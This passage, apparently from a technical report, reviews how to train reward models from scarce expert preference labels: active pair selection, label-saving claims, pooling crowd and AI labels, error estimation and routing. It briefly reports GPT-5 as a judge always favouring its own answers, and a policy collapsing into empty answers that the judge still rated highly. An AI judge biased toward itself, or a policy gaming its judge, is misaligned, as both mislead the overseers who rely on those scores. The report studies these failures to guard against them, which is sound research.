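In a simulation in the same paper, pure uncertainty sampling did much worse than the other methods, including random selection, even after 20,000 labels. Of the 100 artificial comparisons, 40 were close calls that all depended on the same hidden feature difference, and 60 were easy ones that differed in many other ways. Uncertainty sampling used its labels on the 40 close calls, which left the rest of the reward model poorly determined.

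### D-optimal selection on language model features

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) has the broadest comparison of selection rules, covering eight, including random selection, uncertainty sampling and D-optimal selection. Existing "gold" reward models supplied all the labels instead of people. The prompts came from the same two Anthropic datasets, and three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters turned each prompt and answer into a list of features. The reward model was a small network with three hidden layers that took those features as input.

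The formula for I assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which isn't true of a network with hidden layers. Shen and colleagues treated the last hidden layer's output as the features and applied the D-optimal rule to those. They retrained the whole network after each batch, so the features also changed from batch to batch.

Choosing a batch is harder than choosing a single pair, because the 50 best pairs may be 50 versions of the same comparison. D-optimal design can take this into account. If p(1 − p) × v is 3 for a pair, labelling that pair lowers the value for an identical one to 0.75. But 20,000 candidates give too many possible batches of 50 to try them all, so Shen and colleagues used a shortcut. They calculated the determinant for the whole pool, found how fast it would change if each pair counted for slightly more or less, and took the pairs with the largest effect.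 This favours pairs that are unusual in the pool, but it only partly prevents duplicates within a batch.

Shen and colleagues measured how well each reward model ranked 500 answers to every test prompt, and how highly the gold model scored the reward model's top answer. Two versions of the D-optimal rule, one of which also counted the information from earlier batches, beat the other rules and varied less between runs. The paper reports these results as learning curves and doesn't convert them into a percentage of labels saved.

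They also varied the batch size from 125 to 1,000. D-optimal selection worked better with smaller batches, because each batch was chosen using a more up-to-date reward model. Retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes. Batch size made no clear difference for the other rules.

Another experiment let the judge compare answers to different prompts, such as whether an answer about warfarin addresses its question better than an answer about antibiotics addresses its own. With 5,000 answers, this raises the number of possible pairs from 22,500 to millions, and many of these pairs differ in ways that two answers to the same prompt would not. The reward model learned faster from such pairs under nearly every selection rule, and uncertainty sampling gained most.

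This probably would not carry over to experts. A gold reward model scores every answer, so it can easily compare any two, even answers to different questions. A pharmacist would have to read two questions instead of one, which takes longer, and then decide how to weigh a decent answer to a hard question against an excellent answer to an easy one. Pharmacists may differ in how they weigh these, and the extra noise could cancel the gain.

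### How many labels selection saves

The first claim of a large saving in labels came from *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024). The team trained small reward models on features from Gemini Nano and used them to pick the best of 100 answers. To reach the same win rate against unselected Gemini Nano answers, the reward model needed 30,000 labels with random pairs and about a tenth as many with double Thompson sampling. Gemini Nano didn't change during the experiment, so the gain can't have come from the policy writing better answers.

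The labels came from a simulator, a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's crowd labels. It matched about 75% of held-out human labels. The simulator sampled each label from its Bradley–Terry probability, and two samples for the same pair agreed 62% of the time on average. Its labels were therefore noisier than those of the ClinAlign physicians, who agreed with each other about 70% of the time.

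Choosing the pair with the most ensemble disagreement did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect that this rule kept gathering information about answers that were clearly not the best.

In the same group's newer paper, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy along with its reward model. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched conventional training on 200,000. The labels came from a separate reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, and again no person supplied labels during the experiment. The same Gemini-based model also measured the win rates on 1,000 new prompts.

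Asghari and colleagues compared four procedures:

- Offline training collects all the labels on answers from the starting policy, then fits the reward model, then trains the policy.
- Periodic training retrains both from scratch after every 25,600 labels and collects the next labels on the new policy's answers.
- Online training updates both after every 64 labels. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge compares two of them chosen at random.
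- Information-directed exploration is online training in which the judge compares the two answers, out of the 16, on which an ensemble of 100 small scoring heads disagrees most.

Only the last two procedures differ mainly in how they select comparisons. They also differ in the shape of the scoring head, but the more complex head didn't improve the other procedures. The tenfold saving compares the first procedure with the last, so it includes the effects of learning from the current policy's answers and of a change to the training algorithm. Online training used to collapse after a while, and Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal.

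The paper plots a win-rate curve for each procedure but doesn't state how much of the saving is due to selection. Asghari and colleagues say only that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration "each offer enormous gains in data efficiency". They also say they don't intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results, so nobody outside Google can easily measure this share.

The paper's most quoted number, a thousandfold reduction in labels, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b), where n is the number of labels, to the win rates and extended it. On the extended curves, one million labels with their method give the same win rate as one billion offline. The longest offline run had 200,000, so the claim depends on the offline curve keeping its shape up to 5,000 times as many labels.

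The same trend is discouraging for a team with few expert labels. If the advantage grows with the number of labels, it is smaller than tenfold at 1,066 labels, which this method would use up in 17 updates. Asghari and colleagues put the savings in earlier work, which used narrower sets of prompts, at two- to fivefold.

### A null result, and why it differs

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent gain over choosing comparisons at random. They trained four language models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with an online form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons. Each run used about 10,000 comparisons, labelled by one of three reward models or by models in the GPT-5 family. They used the same judge to label the comparisons and to measure the win rate against the starting policy.

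With GPT-5 judges, random selection won every time:

| Task | Policy | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
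| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

With a strong Skywork reward model as the judge of harmlessness, the two methods scored within five points of each other. Active selection was also slower, taking 181 seconds for one cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy, compared with 9 seconds for random selection.

Active selection did seem to offer some protection against collapse. Oh and colleagues tracked each policy's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks as well as its win rate. When Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness against the two weaker judges, its accuracy fell by 10 and 12 points on average with random selection and hardly changed with active selection. Win rates alone would have missed one collapse, in which Gemma-2B ended up returning only empty answers but still had a win rate above 70% according to the judge.

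However, the protection was inconsistent. Across the 21 combinations of model and judge for harmlessness and general instructions, benchmark accuracy fell by more than nine points in six combinations with random selection and in three with active selection. Two of those three also had a drop this large with random selection. Each accuracy figure averages three runs, and a single collapsed run is enough to produce such a drop, so the difference between six and three could easily be due to chance.

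The selection rule probably explains much of the null result. Oh and colleagues first picked the prompts on which the policy's answers varied most, then took the pairs of answers to those prompts that had the largest reward gap according to the policy itself. This is close to the opposite of the near-tie rule, and it favours pairs with a small p(1 − p). Shen and colleagues had tested a similar rule, which did worse than D-optimal selection. The rule used by Oh and colleagues lost to random selection in all six GPT-5 tests, which suggests that it was choosing bad pairs. That is little evidence about better rules, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one.

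The other differences matter too:

| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues | Shen and colleagues | Zhao and Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | AI reward model | AI reward models and GPT-5 | AI reward models | crowd workers |
| What the labels train | reward model, then policy | policy directly | reward model | scoring layer |
| Who writes the answers | the current policy | the current policy | fixed language models | an existing dataset |
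| Rule under test | most disagreement | largest reward gap | D-optimal | near-tie |
| Main comparison | offline training | random pairs, online | seven other rules | five other rules |

The tenfold gain and the null result come from different comparisons, so the two papers may conflict less than their headline results suggest. Oh and colleagues compared two online methods, so both had the benefit of fresh answers. Asghari and colleagues' matching comparison is between online training and information-directed exploration, but they give no figure for it.

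Oh and colleagues' explanation is that answers from the current policy are already so informative that there is no need to select among them. That may be part of the reason, but Asghari and colleagues also drew answers from the current policy and still report a large gain from selection.

A well-chosen label can contribute to more policy updates when it is used to train a reward model. In DPO, each label adjusts the policy on one pair of answers. In Asghari and colleagues' method, the labels improve a reward model, which then scores new answers that no judge has seen. Every 64 labels supported policy updates on 256 different pairs. Training the policy without a reward model worked a little better than offline training but was not competitive with their main method.

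The number of labels could also matter. Oh and colleagues used about 10,000, while the Google group used well over that and saw larger gains as the number grew. But Zhao and Jun, who trained only a scoring layer, found gains with batches of 50. The ratio of labels to trainable weights may be a better guide than the number of labels alone.

An experiment that would settle this would change only the selection rule and use experts as the judges. None of these studies had specialists label anything, and Ye and Benton also report a null result for selection. For a team that trains a scoring layer or a small network on a general reward model's features, the closest evidence comes from Shen and colleagues, Zhao and Jun, and Dwaracherla and colleagues, who all found that a good rule beat random selection. We can only guess how much such a rule would save with a thousand expert labels, and a factor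 of two would be an optimistic guess.

### Selecting pairs for experts to judge

The twentyfold overhead in Oh and colleagues' experiments is a serious drawback when an AI judge answers in a second, but it hardly matters when each verdict takes a specialist 15 minutes. If a panel judges a batch in parallel in that time, active selection lengthens the cycle from 15 minutes to 18. The extra 172 seconds on one graphics processor cost less than 50 cents at an assumed $10 an hour. A selection rule that saved only 5% of the training labels would save 53 labels, worth about $2,000.

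Scheduling is a bigger burden. A batch of 50 pairs takes 12.5 hours of work, and the next batch can't begin until the team has collected the verdicts and refitted the model. Ten specialists working at the same time could finish a batch in 75 minutes. If they fit the work around their clinics, a batch might take a week, and 21 rounds would then take five months. Five batches of about 200 would be easier to arrange but would lose some of the benefit.

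Experts disagree most on near-ties, as they did in HealthBench, so a rule that seeks them out will spend the labelling budget on the comparisons where experts are least likely to agree.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the Fisher information already accounts for experts disagreeing on close pairs. Random mistakes aren't a reason to avoid near-ties either. If experts accidentally give the wrong verdict 10% of the time, and the fitting accounts for this, the information falls from 0.25 to about 0.16 for a gap of 0, from 0.105 to about 0.045 for a gap of 2, and from 0.018 to about 0.002 for a gap of 4. Lopsided pairs lose a larger share because a verdict for the lower-scoring option is now more likely to be a mistake than a sign that the weights are wrong.

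Uncertainty sampling does harm when experts disagree over standards. Suppose half of a legal panel values a full survey of the precedents and the other half values a short, usable answer. When a pair contains one answer of each kind, the label depends on which lawyer receives it. A random sample would include such pairs in proportion to how common they are, but uncertainty sampling would keep selecting them, because the prediction stays at one half however many labels are collected. A medical pool might contain many such pairs, given how often the ClinAlign physicians disagreed.

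Rules that use an ensemble or a margin of error work better here. Once the labels show that a kind of pair is evenly split, the members of the ensemble all predict about 50%, so they no longer disagree. The margin of error shrinks too. Both rules then select other kinds of pairs, but only after some labels have gone to the evenly split ones. A team could also give experts a "too close to call" option and drop the pairs they mark that way, much as Chen and colleagues advise.

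Confident mistakes are harder to catch, and no selection rule that relies on the model's own predictions will find them reliably. Suppose a general-purpose reward model scores the long, friendly answer that approves ibuprofen 4 points above the correct one. It then predicts about a 2% chance that the pharmacist will prefer the correct answer, so p(1 − p) is 0.018. The pair ranks near the bottom of the list, even though it is the one the team most needs the pharmacist to judge. An ensemble of scoring heads may not help, because the heads share the same features and can make the same error. Double Thompson sampling is less likely to miss these mistakes, since it sends the judge answers that the reward model rates highly, and an overrated answer is likely to be among them.

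A simple precaution is to choose part of each batch at random. If the reward model is confidently wrong on 10% of the pool, 200 random labels will reveal about 20 of these mistakes, enough to show a pattern such as a preference for longer responses. The team can also use the random labels for regular checks on its selection rule, by training one reward model on them and another on an equal number of selected labels, then comparing the two on the test set, although this would detect only a large difference.

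The test comparisons have to be a random sample. A test set full of near-ties would make every reward model look poor and show little about how the model ranks the answers a policy normally produces.

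## Combining expert labels with crowd and AI labels

Active selection leaves most of the 20,000 prepared comparisons without an expert label. Crowd workers or a language model could label these very cheaply. Whether those labels help depends on why they differ from the experts' labels.

In ClinAlign, lay users' choices matched the experts' verdict at best 64% of the time. Suppose a label with that rate of agreement costs 75 cents and an expert label costs $37.50. If the experts are always right and the disagreements are random, the (2p − 1)² rule makes the cheaper label worth 0.28², or about 0.08, of an expert label. Fifty of the cheaper labels then cost as much as one expert label but provide about 3.9 times as much information.

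The advantage would be even larger if experts also make random mistakes. If physicians are right 82% of the time and everyone's errors are independent, a lay user who agrees with them 64% of the time must be right about 72% of the time. A lay label is then worth almost half as much as a physician's and costs one fiftieth as much, so the team should buy almost no physician labels.

The conclusion reverses if lay users and experts disagree because they apply different standards. Suppose lay users favour the friendlier answer and physicians don't care about friendliness. Increasing the number of lay labels from a thousand to a million would teach the reward model more precisely how much lay users value friendliness, but wouldn't bring it closer to the physicians' standard.

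Even an unlimited supply of lay labels is worth only 1/(hd²) expert labels, where d is the gap between the weights lay users and experts put on a feature, and h again measures how much a typical comparison reveals about the weight on that feature. This is the same threshold as for refitting one weight of a general reward model. With h = 0.2, the lay labels are worth 500 expert labels when d is 0.1, and only 20 when d is 0.5.

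### AI judges against clinicians

Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, tested five language models as judges of clinical advice about hospital patients. The human judges were four board-certified physicians. Two orthopaedic surgeons judged cases involving the spine, and two family doctors judged cases involving obesity. Without knowing which system had written which answer, they compared the advice of CLR-voyance-8B, a model that Nagar and colleagues had trained for this work, with that of GPT-5 and two smaller models. The table shows how often each AI judge matched the verdicts on which both physicians in a group agreed:

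| AI judge | Agreement, spine | Agreement, obesity | Kappa, spine | Kappa, obesity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 64.9% | 85.7% | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| MedGemma-27B | 78.4% | 85.0% | −0.03 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.5% | 84.2% | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.4% | 78.2% | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 | 43.2% | 69.2% | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The percentages are consistent with 74 spine cases and 133 obesity cases, so the margins of error are around 11 and 7 points. The judges did fairly well on the obesity cases, although leaving out cases on which the doctors disagreed made the task easier. No judge did better than chance on the spine cases. The surgeons preferred CLR-voyance-8B in 86 to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model it was compared with, so a judge that always picked it would have agreed with them more often than any of the five judges did.

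GPT-5 made the most clearly systematic error. It preferred its own answer to CLR-voyance-8B's every time, whereas the surgeons preferred CLR-voyance-8B's answer in 85.6% of those comparisons and the family doctors did in 48.0%. More labels from GPT-5 would have repeated this preference, and a reward model trained on them would have learned to favour whatever distinguishes GPT-5's answers. A team can avoid this particular error by never letting a model judge its own answers.

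The surgeons and family doctors also wanted different kinds of answers. CLR-voyance-8B's answers were about 8,300 characters long, and GPT-5's were about 3,000. The surgeons valued an exhaustive list because they thought missing an item could be negligence. The family doctors wanted the answer first and fewer unnecessary tests. An AI judge that suits one group may therefore be systematically wrong for the other. All five judges date from 2025, and newer models may agree better with both groups.

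### Finding out which kind of error it is

An AI judge can label all 1,066 of the team's expert-labelled comparisons for almost nothing, while crowd labels would cost about $800 at 75 cents each. The team can then look for patterns in where the AI or crowd labels disagree with the expert labels.

Random errors should be equally common whatever the answers look like. Suppose the experts chose the longer answer in 640 pairs and the shorter one in 426. If the crowd's errors were random, it would disagree with the experts about 36% of the time in each group, and the two rates would rarely differ by more than six points. If the crowd disagrees on 28% of the first group and 48% of the second, it favours length more than the experts do.

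A second check is to ask the cheap judge again with the answers in the opposite order. If its verdict changes, the verdict is at least partly random, but a verdict that stays the same and still contradicts the expert suggests that the judge is using a different standard or that the expert made a mistake. A more direct test is to train reward models on increasing numbers of cheap labels and measure each model's accuracy against expert verdicts. If the label errors are random, accuracy keeps rising well past that of the labels, but if it levels off near the labels' accuracy, adding more of them won't help.

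### Pooling labels with different weights

A team that trains on both kinds of label can give cheap labels less weight than expert ones. For a single feature weight, the best combination is an average of the expert-label and cheap-label estimates, each weighted in inverse proportion to its squared error. If cheap labels are unlimited, this average is as good as an estimate from 1,066 + 1/(hd²) expert labels. With d = 0.1, the cheap labels raise the effective number of expert labels from 1,066 to 1,566. With d = 0.5, they raise it only to 1,086, but they do no harm if weighted correctly.

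Counting crowd and expert labels equally can do a lot of harm. If the team adds 20,000 crowd labels, they make up 95% of the total. If the weight estimated from the crowd labels is then off by 0.5, the weight estimated from the pooled labels is off by about 0.47, compared with a typical error of 0.07 from the expert labels alone.

No single setting suits every feature, because the crowd may agree closely with experts on clarity and hardly at all on caution. A team can try a few settings and compare the resulting reward models on its held-back expert comparisons, but 267 comparisons are only enough to distinguish settings whose results differ a lot.

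A related method builds the cheap judge's unreliability into the Bradley–Terry model:

P(judge prefers A) = e × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − e)/2

Here e is the judge's expertise, from 0 for someone who guesses to 1 for someone who follows the reward model's probabilities. When a label strongly contradicts the reward model's scores, the formula reduces its effect on training if the judge has low expertise. If the reward model scores A 4 points above B and an expert with e = 1 picks B, the gradient's size is 0.98, almost its maximum. If a crowd worker with e = 0.28 picks B, the size is 0.014, because under the formula the choice was probably a guess.

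*REALM* (2026) applies this mixture to fine-tuning language models on labelled examples, and estimates each annotator's expertise from only the labels and the annotators' identities. It beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 configurations, by 5.0 percentage points on average. The label noise was simulated, so the result covers careless annotators better than those who consistently apply their own standard, such as a crowd worker who always prefers the friendlier answer. The formula accounts for guessing but not for that kind of consistent preference.

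Another option is to train on the cheap labels first and the expert labels last. Cohere's two-stage training for Command A was similar, although its better second set mixed human and AI judgments. This is the same procedure as fine-tuning a general-purpose reward model, and it has the same weakness. The expert labels change how the model scores only the features that the experts' comparisons test, and the crowd's preferences still determine how it scores everything else. If few of the pharmacist's pairs differ in friendliness, the model will still reward friendliness as much as lay users do.

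### Estimating each source's error rate

Statisticians have long estimated judges' error rates without knowing the right answers. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the approach to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, which uses expectation-maximisation. The procedure commonly starts with the majority vote as a first estimate of the right answers and counts how often each judge matches it. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the more accurate judges, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

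With three judges, simple algebra gives much the same result. Write e for 2p − 1, where p is how often a judge is right. If two judges make independent errors and agree a fraction a of the time, then 2a − 1 equals the product of their two e values. Three judges give three such products, which determine all three accuracies. For example,

e(expert)² = (expert–crowd product × expert–AI product) / (crowd–AI product)

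Suppose the expert is right 82% of the time, the crowd 72% and an AI judge 75%. With independent errors, the crowd and the AI agree on 61% of pairs, and the method recovers all three accuracies correctly. If the crowd and the AI share a taste for long answers, they might agree on 75% of pairs instead:

| Judge | Truly right | Estimate, independent errors | Estimate, shared taste |
|---|---|---|---|
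| Expert | 82% | 82% | 71% |
| Crowd | 72% | 72% | 83% |
| AI judge | 75% | 75% | 88% |

Language models learn from text and ratings by ordinary people, so a crowd and an AI judge could easily share preferences that experts lack. If they do, a method that estimates reliability from agreement between sources will rate the expert as the least reliable of the three and give the expert's labels the least weight. A team can prevent this by treating the expert labels as the reference and measuring the other sources only against them.

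Crowd annotators may also judge by different standards. Zhou and Biyik used simulated labels in most of their experiments on active selection. When they switched to real crowd labels, none of their methods fitted the labels well, and none did better with active selection than with random selection. They suspect the annotators had more than one kind of preference.

*PrefMoE* (2026) handles mixed preferences by training several small reward models and a router that sets how much each contributes to a prediction. Its labels came from up to 100 crowd annotators who compared the movements of simulated robots. Using two small models instead of one clearly improved the results. For a hopping robot, one model seemed to reward a stable gait and the other forward progress. The same design could in principle separate the surgeons' preference for completeness from the family doctors' preference for brevity,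 but each small model would then train on only part of an already small set of expert labels.

### Correcting cheap labels with a shared sample

Cheap labels can help even when they are biased, if experts also label a random sample of the same comparisons. Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 comparisons and prefers a new policy in 62% of them. Experts label a random 300 of those comparisons and prefer the policy in 55%, while the AI judge prefers it in 63% of the same 300. The AI judge overrates the policy by eight points, so the corrected win rate is 62% minus eight points, or 54%. On average, this correction removes all of the AI judge's bias, however large.

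The price of this protection is that biased labels save little money. If each verdict comes up about half the time, the correlation between cheap and expert labels is r = 2a − 1, where a is how often they agree. Scaling the correction to fit that correlation cuts the variance of the estimate by at most r², no matter how many cheap labels the team buys. At 64% agreement that is 8%. If a cheap label costs a fraction c of an expert one, the best split of the budget multiplies the information per dollar by

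1 / (√(1 − r²) + r√c)²

The table applies this to cheap labels that cost one fiftieth as much as expert labels. A value of 1 means the team would do equally well buying only expert labels.

| Cheap labels match experts | Cheap labels alone, if disagreements are random | Cheap and expert labels, with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 18 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 32 | 2.0 |

When the cheap judge agrees with the experts 64% of the time, the fourfold gain from the opening example disappears once the team stops assuming that the judge's errors are random. Correcting for those errors is worthwhile only when the judge agrees closely with the experts. Such close agreement may be impossible in medicine, because physicians' own mistakes would limit even a flawless judge to about 82% agreement with them.

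These figures are for estimating a proportion such as a win rate, and they are a rough guide at best for training. The method itself does carry over to training a reward model. The corrected loss is the average loss on all the cheap labels, plus the average difference between the expert loss and the cheap loss on the shared sample. Where the two judges agree, the difference is zero. Where they disagree, let g be the number of points by which the reward model puts the cheap judge's choice ahead of the expert's. The difference is then

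−log σ(−g) + log σ(g) = g

The correction penalises the reward model for agreeing with the cheap judge on pairs where the expert disagrees. The penalty has no lower limit, so a large network could keep reducing its loss by giving extreme scores to a few hundred of these pairs. The correction therefore suits a reward model with only a few trainable weights.

### Dividing a budget between scores and preferences

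*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for dividing a fixed budget between two kinds of human judgement. The expensive kind is a true score, and the cheap kind is a preference, meaning a judgement of which of two AI guesses is closer to the true score. In one of the paper's tests, the score is how polite an online request is, from 1 to 25. If two language models guess 14 and 18, a person can pick the closer guess, which gives a little information, or score the request, which gives much more.

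A preference costs 1 unit, and a true score, which reveals the preference as well, costs ρ units. The aim is to estimate some statistic as precisely as possible. Each example pulls the estimate up or down by some amount, and three quantities describe how well the team can know that pull. The first, e₁, is its total variation. Of that variation, e₂ is the part that the AI guesses and the preference together can predict, and e₃ is the part that the AI guesses alone can predict. The team should buy some preferences if

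ρ > (e₁ − e₃) / (e₂ − e₃)

The top line is the information a true score adds to the free AI guesses, and the bottom line is the information a preference adds. Preferences should be included when the price ratio is larger than the information ratio.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If a share α of examples gets a true score and a share γ gets at least a preference, the variance of the best estimate is proportional to

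(e₁ − e₂)/α + (e₂ − e₃)/γ + e₃

The cost per example is (ρ − 1)α + γ. For a fixed cost, the variance is smallest when

γ/α = √((ρ − 1)(e₂ − e₃)/(e₁ − e₂))

This ratio exceeds 1 exactly when, under the rule, buying preferences is worthwhile. For example, if e₁, e₂ and e₃ are 10, 6 and 4, buying preferences is worthwhile when a true score costs more than three times as much as a preference. At a price ratio of 50, the best plan collects preferences on about five examples for every one that it scores, but 93% of the money still goes to true scores.

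Dong and colleagues also prove that preferences can't fully replace true scores. If the scores contain any information that the preferences don't, the variance grows without limit as the share of scored examples approaches zero. With enough data, though, their method does at least about as well as spending the whole budget on true scores, even if its predictions are poor.

The guarantees depend on assumptions that crowd labels would break. The theory assumes that the true score and the two guesses fully determine each preference, so labelers never make mistakes or apply a different standard. If crowd workers judge by friendliness, their preferences don't mean what the theory takes them to mean. The calculation above also assumes that the team picks examples for each kind of judgement at random and can predict each example's pull perfectly.

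The method also needs a first batch of fully scored examples to work out the split. In the politeness test, that batch had 1,000 requests, about the number of training labels in the specialist budget. Each score was an average from five human evaluators, and Dong and colleagues calculated the preferences from these scores rather than collecting them from people. Their estimates of how hedging words relate to politeness were more precise than estimates from true scores alone at the same cost. Training a reward model involves far more unknowns than estimating a dataset statistic like this one, so the rule is most useful to a reward-model team as a reminder to compare the price of each kind of label with the information it provides before buying cheap labels in bulk.

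### Sending likely AI errors to people

A team can also use routing, which means choosing for each comparison whether an expert or a cheaper judge labels it. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a language model label every pair, then sent people the pairs it had probably got wrong. They report that this matches full human labelling while using 6 to 7% as many human labels.

Their method works in rounds:

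1. GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini labels every comparison, following a short written description of what makes a good answer.
2. A reward model trains on those labels, then scores the same comparisons. The system ranks them by how far the reward model puts the AI's choice ahead.
3. At the top of the ranking, the reward model and the AI label agree strongly, and the system keeps the label. At the very bottom, the reward model strongly prefers the other answer, and the system reverses the label without asking anyone.
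4. People label a batch that starts just above the reversed pairs, where AI errors should be common.
5. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels from the upper part of the ranking.

Xu and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and on OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. With GPT-4o as the first judge, accuracy on the Anthropic data rose from 74.7% to 89.6% after people labelled 6% of the comparisons. On the summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after they labelled 7%. On the Anthropic data, the targeted method gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label as having people label the same number of randomly chosen comparisons. On the summaries, it gained 5.3 times as much.

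The way the system handled the human labels mattered as much as having them. The next table gives accuracy after five rounds that started from GPT-4o mini's labels:

| Procedure | Anthropic data | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels at normal weight, doubtful AI labels kept | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

On the Anthropic data, the second procedure used about 8,000 human labels and gained a tenth of a point. The AI labels outnumbered the human labels and cancelled their effect, much as equal weighting does in the pooling example. Repeating each human label eight times worked worse than repeating it four times, especially in later rounds, probably because the reward model began to overfit the repeated labels.

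The first row is also evidence that most of the errors in the AI labels were systematic. The reward model started from roughly 40,000 labels by GPT-4o mini and stayed near 75% accuracy, although the same type of model reached 91.8% with better labels. If the errors had been random, training on so many labels should have averaged most of them out.

Xu and colleagues then used the final reward models to relabel each full dataset and trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on the result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, preferred that policy to its starting version 58.1% of the time on the Anthropic data, compared with 55.7% for a policy trained on all the human labels. On the summaries, the rates were 62.3% and 60.2%.

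Xu and colleagues simulated the human annotator with crowd and annotator labels that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published, so no person labelled anything for this experiment. They first trained a reward model on the published labels and reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of the Anthropic labels and 20% of the OpenAI labels. They then treated the altered labels as the truth in all the experiments, and their claim of parity is relative to those labels. They altered the labels because these datasets contain many annotation errors, and a policy trained on the altered labels did score better. But the alteration also removed the disagreements that a reward model can't predict, so the simulated annotator was far more consistent than real people are.

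Specialist labels would be a harder test of the method, because it sends people the pairs that the reward model has trouble ranking, and specialists may disagree with each other on those pairs. Every mistake they made there would count four times. The labels would also still be expensive, since 6% of Anthropic's 161,000 comparisons is about 9,700 labels, which would cost over $360,000 at $37.50 each.

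As with active selection, the AI's most consistent mistakes are hard to catch this way, because the reward model learns them from the AI's labels and puts those pairs at the top of the ranking, where people check very few of them. Xu and colleagues guard against this by asking people about a small sample from the top, less than 0.1% of the data. For 20,000 comparisons that would be fewer than 20 pairs, and a specialist team should check far more.

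Collecting the human labels over several rounds instead of all at once raised accuracy by up to 4.2 points, but very small batches brought no clear further benefit. Xu and colleagues recommend about two batches, which is practical for busy experts.

### Using human-checked examples to guide AI labels

Liu and colleagues at Skywork used human labels to guide AI judges, rather than handing difficult pairs to people. They curated the 26 million preference pairs for training their reward models this way. The human labels came from trained annotators without specialist qualifications.

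The first stage ran for eight rounds and gathered about a million pairs. In each round, annotators verified some pairs and a group of language models labelled others. The system trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the annotators' labels. For each human-checked pair, it then retrieved similar pairs from the unverified pool. It retrieved eight if the reward model had got the checked pair wrong, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if the model had got it right, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct preference. The language models labelled the new pairs using similar human-checked pairs and their labels as examples.

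In this way, a pharmacist's correction on one warfarin question could shape the AI labels on eight related questions. If a reward model predicted 266 of 1,066 expert labels incorrectly and the other 800 correctly with 90% confidence, the system would fetch 2,928 new pairs in a round.

The second stage needed no new human labels. The best reward model so far scored tens of millions of public pairs, and a pair kept its existing label if the scores matched it. Language models relabelled the rest, again with human-checked examples in their prompts. Another filter used a second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs. About five million pairs passed because their original labels agreed with that model and also with either the language models or the best reward model.

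Liu and colleagues found that 12 million uncurated pairs added almost nothing. They also tested the parts of one round separately, measuring the average score on reward-model benchmarks. Filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-checked pairs raised the score 0.9 points above AI filtering alone. AI filtering may have done poorly partly because it relied on language models from early 2025, and Liu and colleagues say they couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models at this scale.

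What the annotators had in front of them also made a large difference:

| Annotators' materials | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting reward model, no new labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, plus notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| The same, plus search engines, AI assistants and a full protocol | 74.2 |

Each group of labels covered a different set of pairs, and this alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points. It could therefore account for the whole 0.4-point gain from bare verdicts, but the 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is too large to explain this way. Part of that larger gain may not carry over to specialists, because some of what annotators learn from a search engine is already familiar to them. A pharmacist, for example, already knows that warfarin and ibuprofen interact. Specialists may still benefit from the time and the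 written guidance.

The filter in the second stage depends on a reward model trained only on human-checked labels, and a thousand expert labels would produce a weaker one than Skywork had. A weak filter can still help if its errors are independent of the crowd's. For example, if the crowd's labels are right 64% of the time and the expert-trained reward model is right 70% of the time, they agree on 56% of pairs, and those labels are right 81% of the time. But if both favour long answers, they will agree on many pairs where the longer answer is worse, and the filter will keep those wrong labels. Before training on the filtered set, the team should have specialists judge a random 100 of the pairs that passed. This check costs $3,750 and measures the accuracy of the labels to within about eight percentage points.

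## Using AI-written critiques to stretch a small set of labels

When a language model labels a comparison, it returns A or B. For little more money, it can also write a critique, a short assessment of an answer's strengths and faults. In a critique of answer B to the warfarin question, the model might point out that B approves ibuprofen for a patient on a blood thinner. The pharmacist rejected B for that reason, but the label doesn't record it.

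Developers use AI-written critiques in three ways. They can attach a critique to each answer before a conventional reward model scores it. They can train a generative reward model to write its own critiques, using the expert labels to sort good critiques from bad ones. Or they can show critiques to the experts as they judge the answers.

### Critiques as extra input to a reward model

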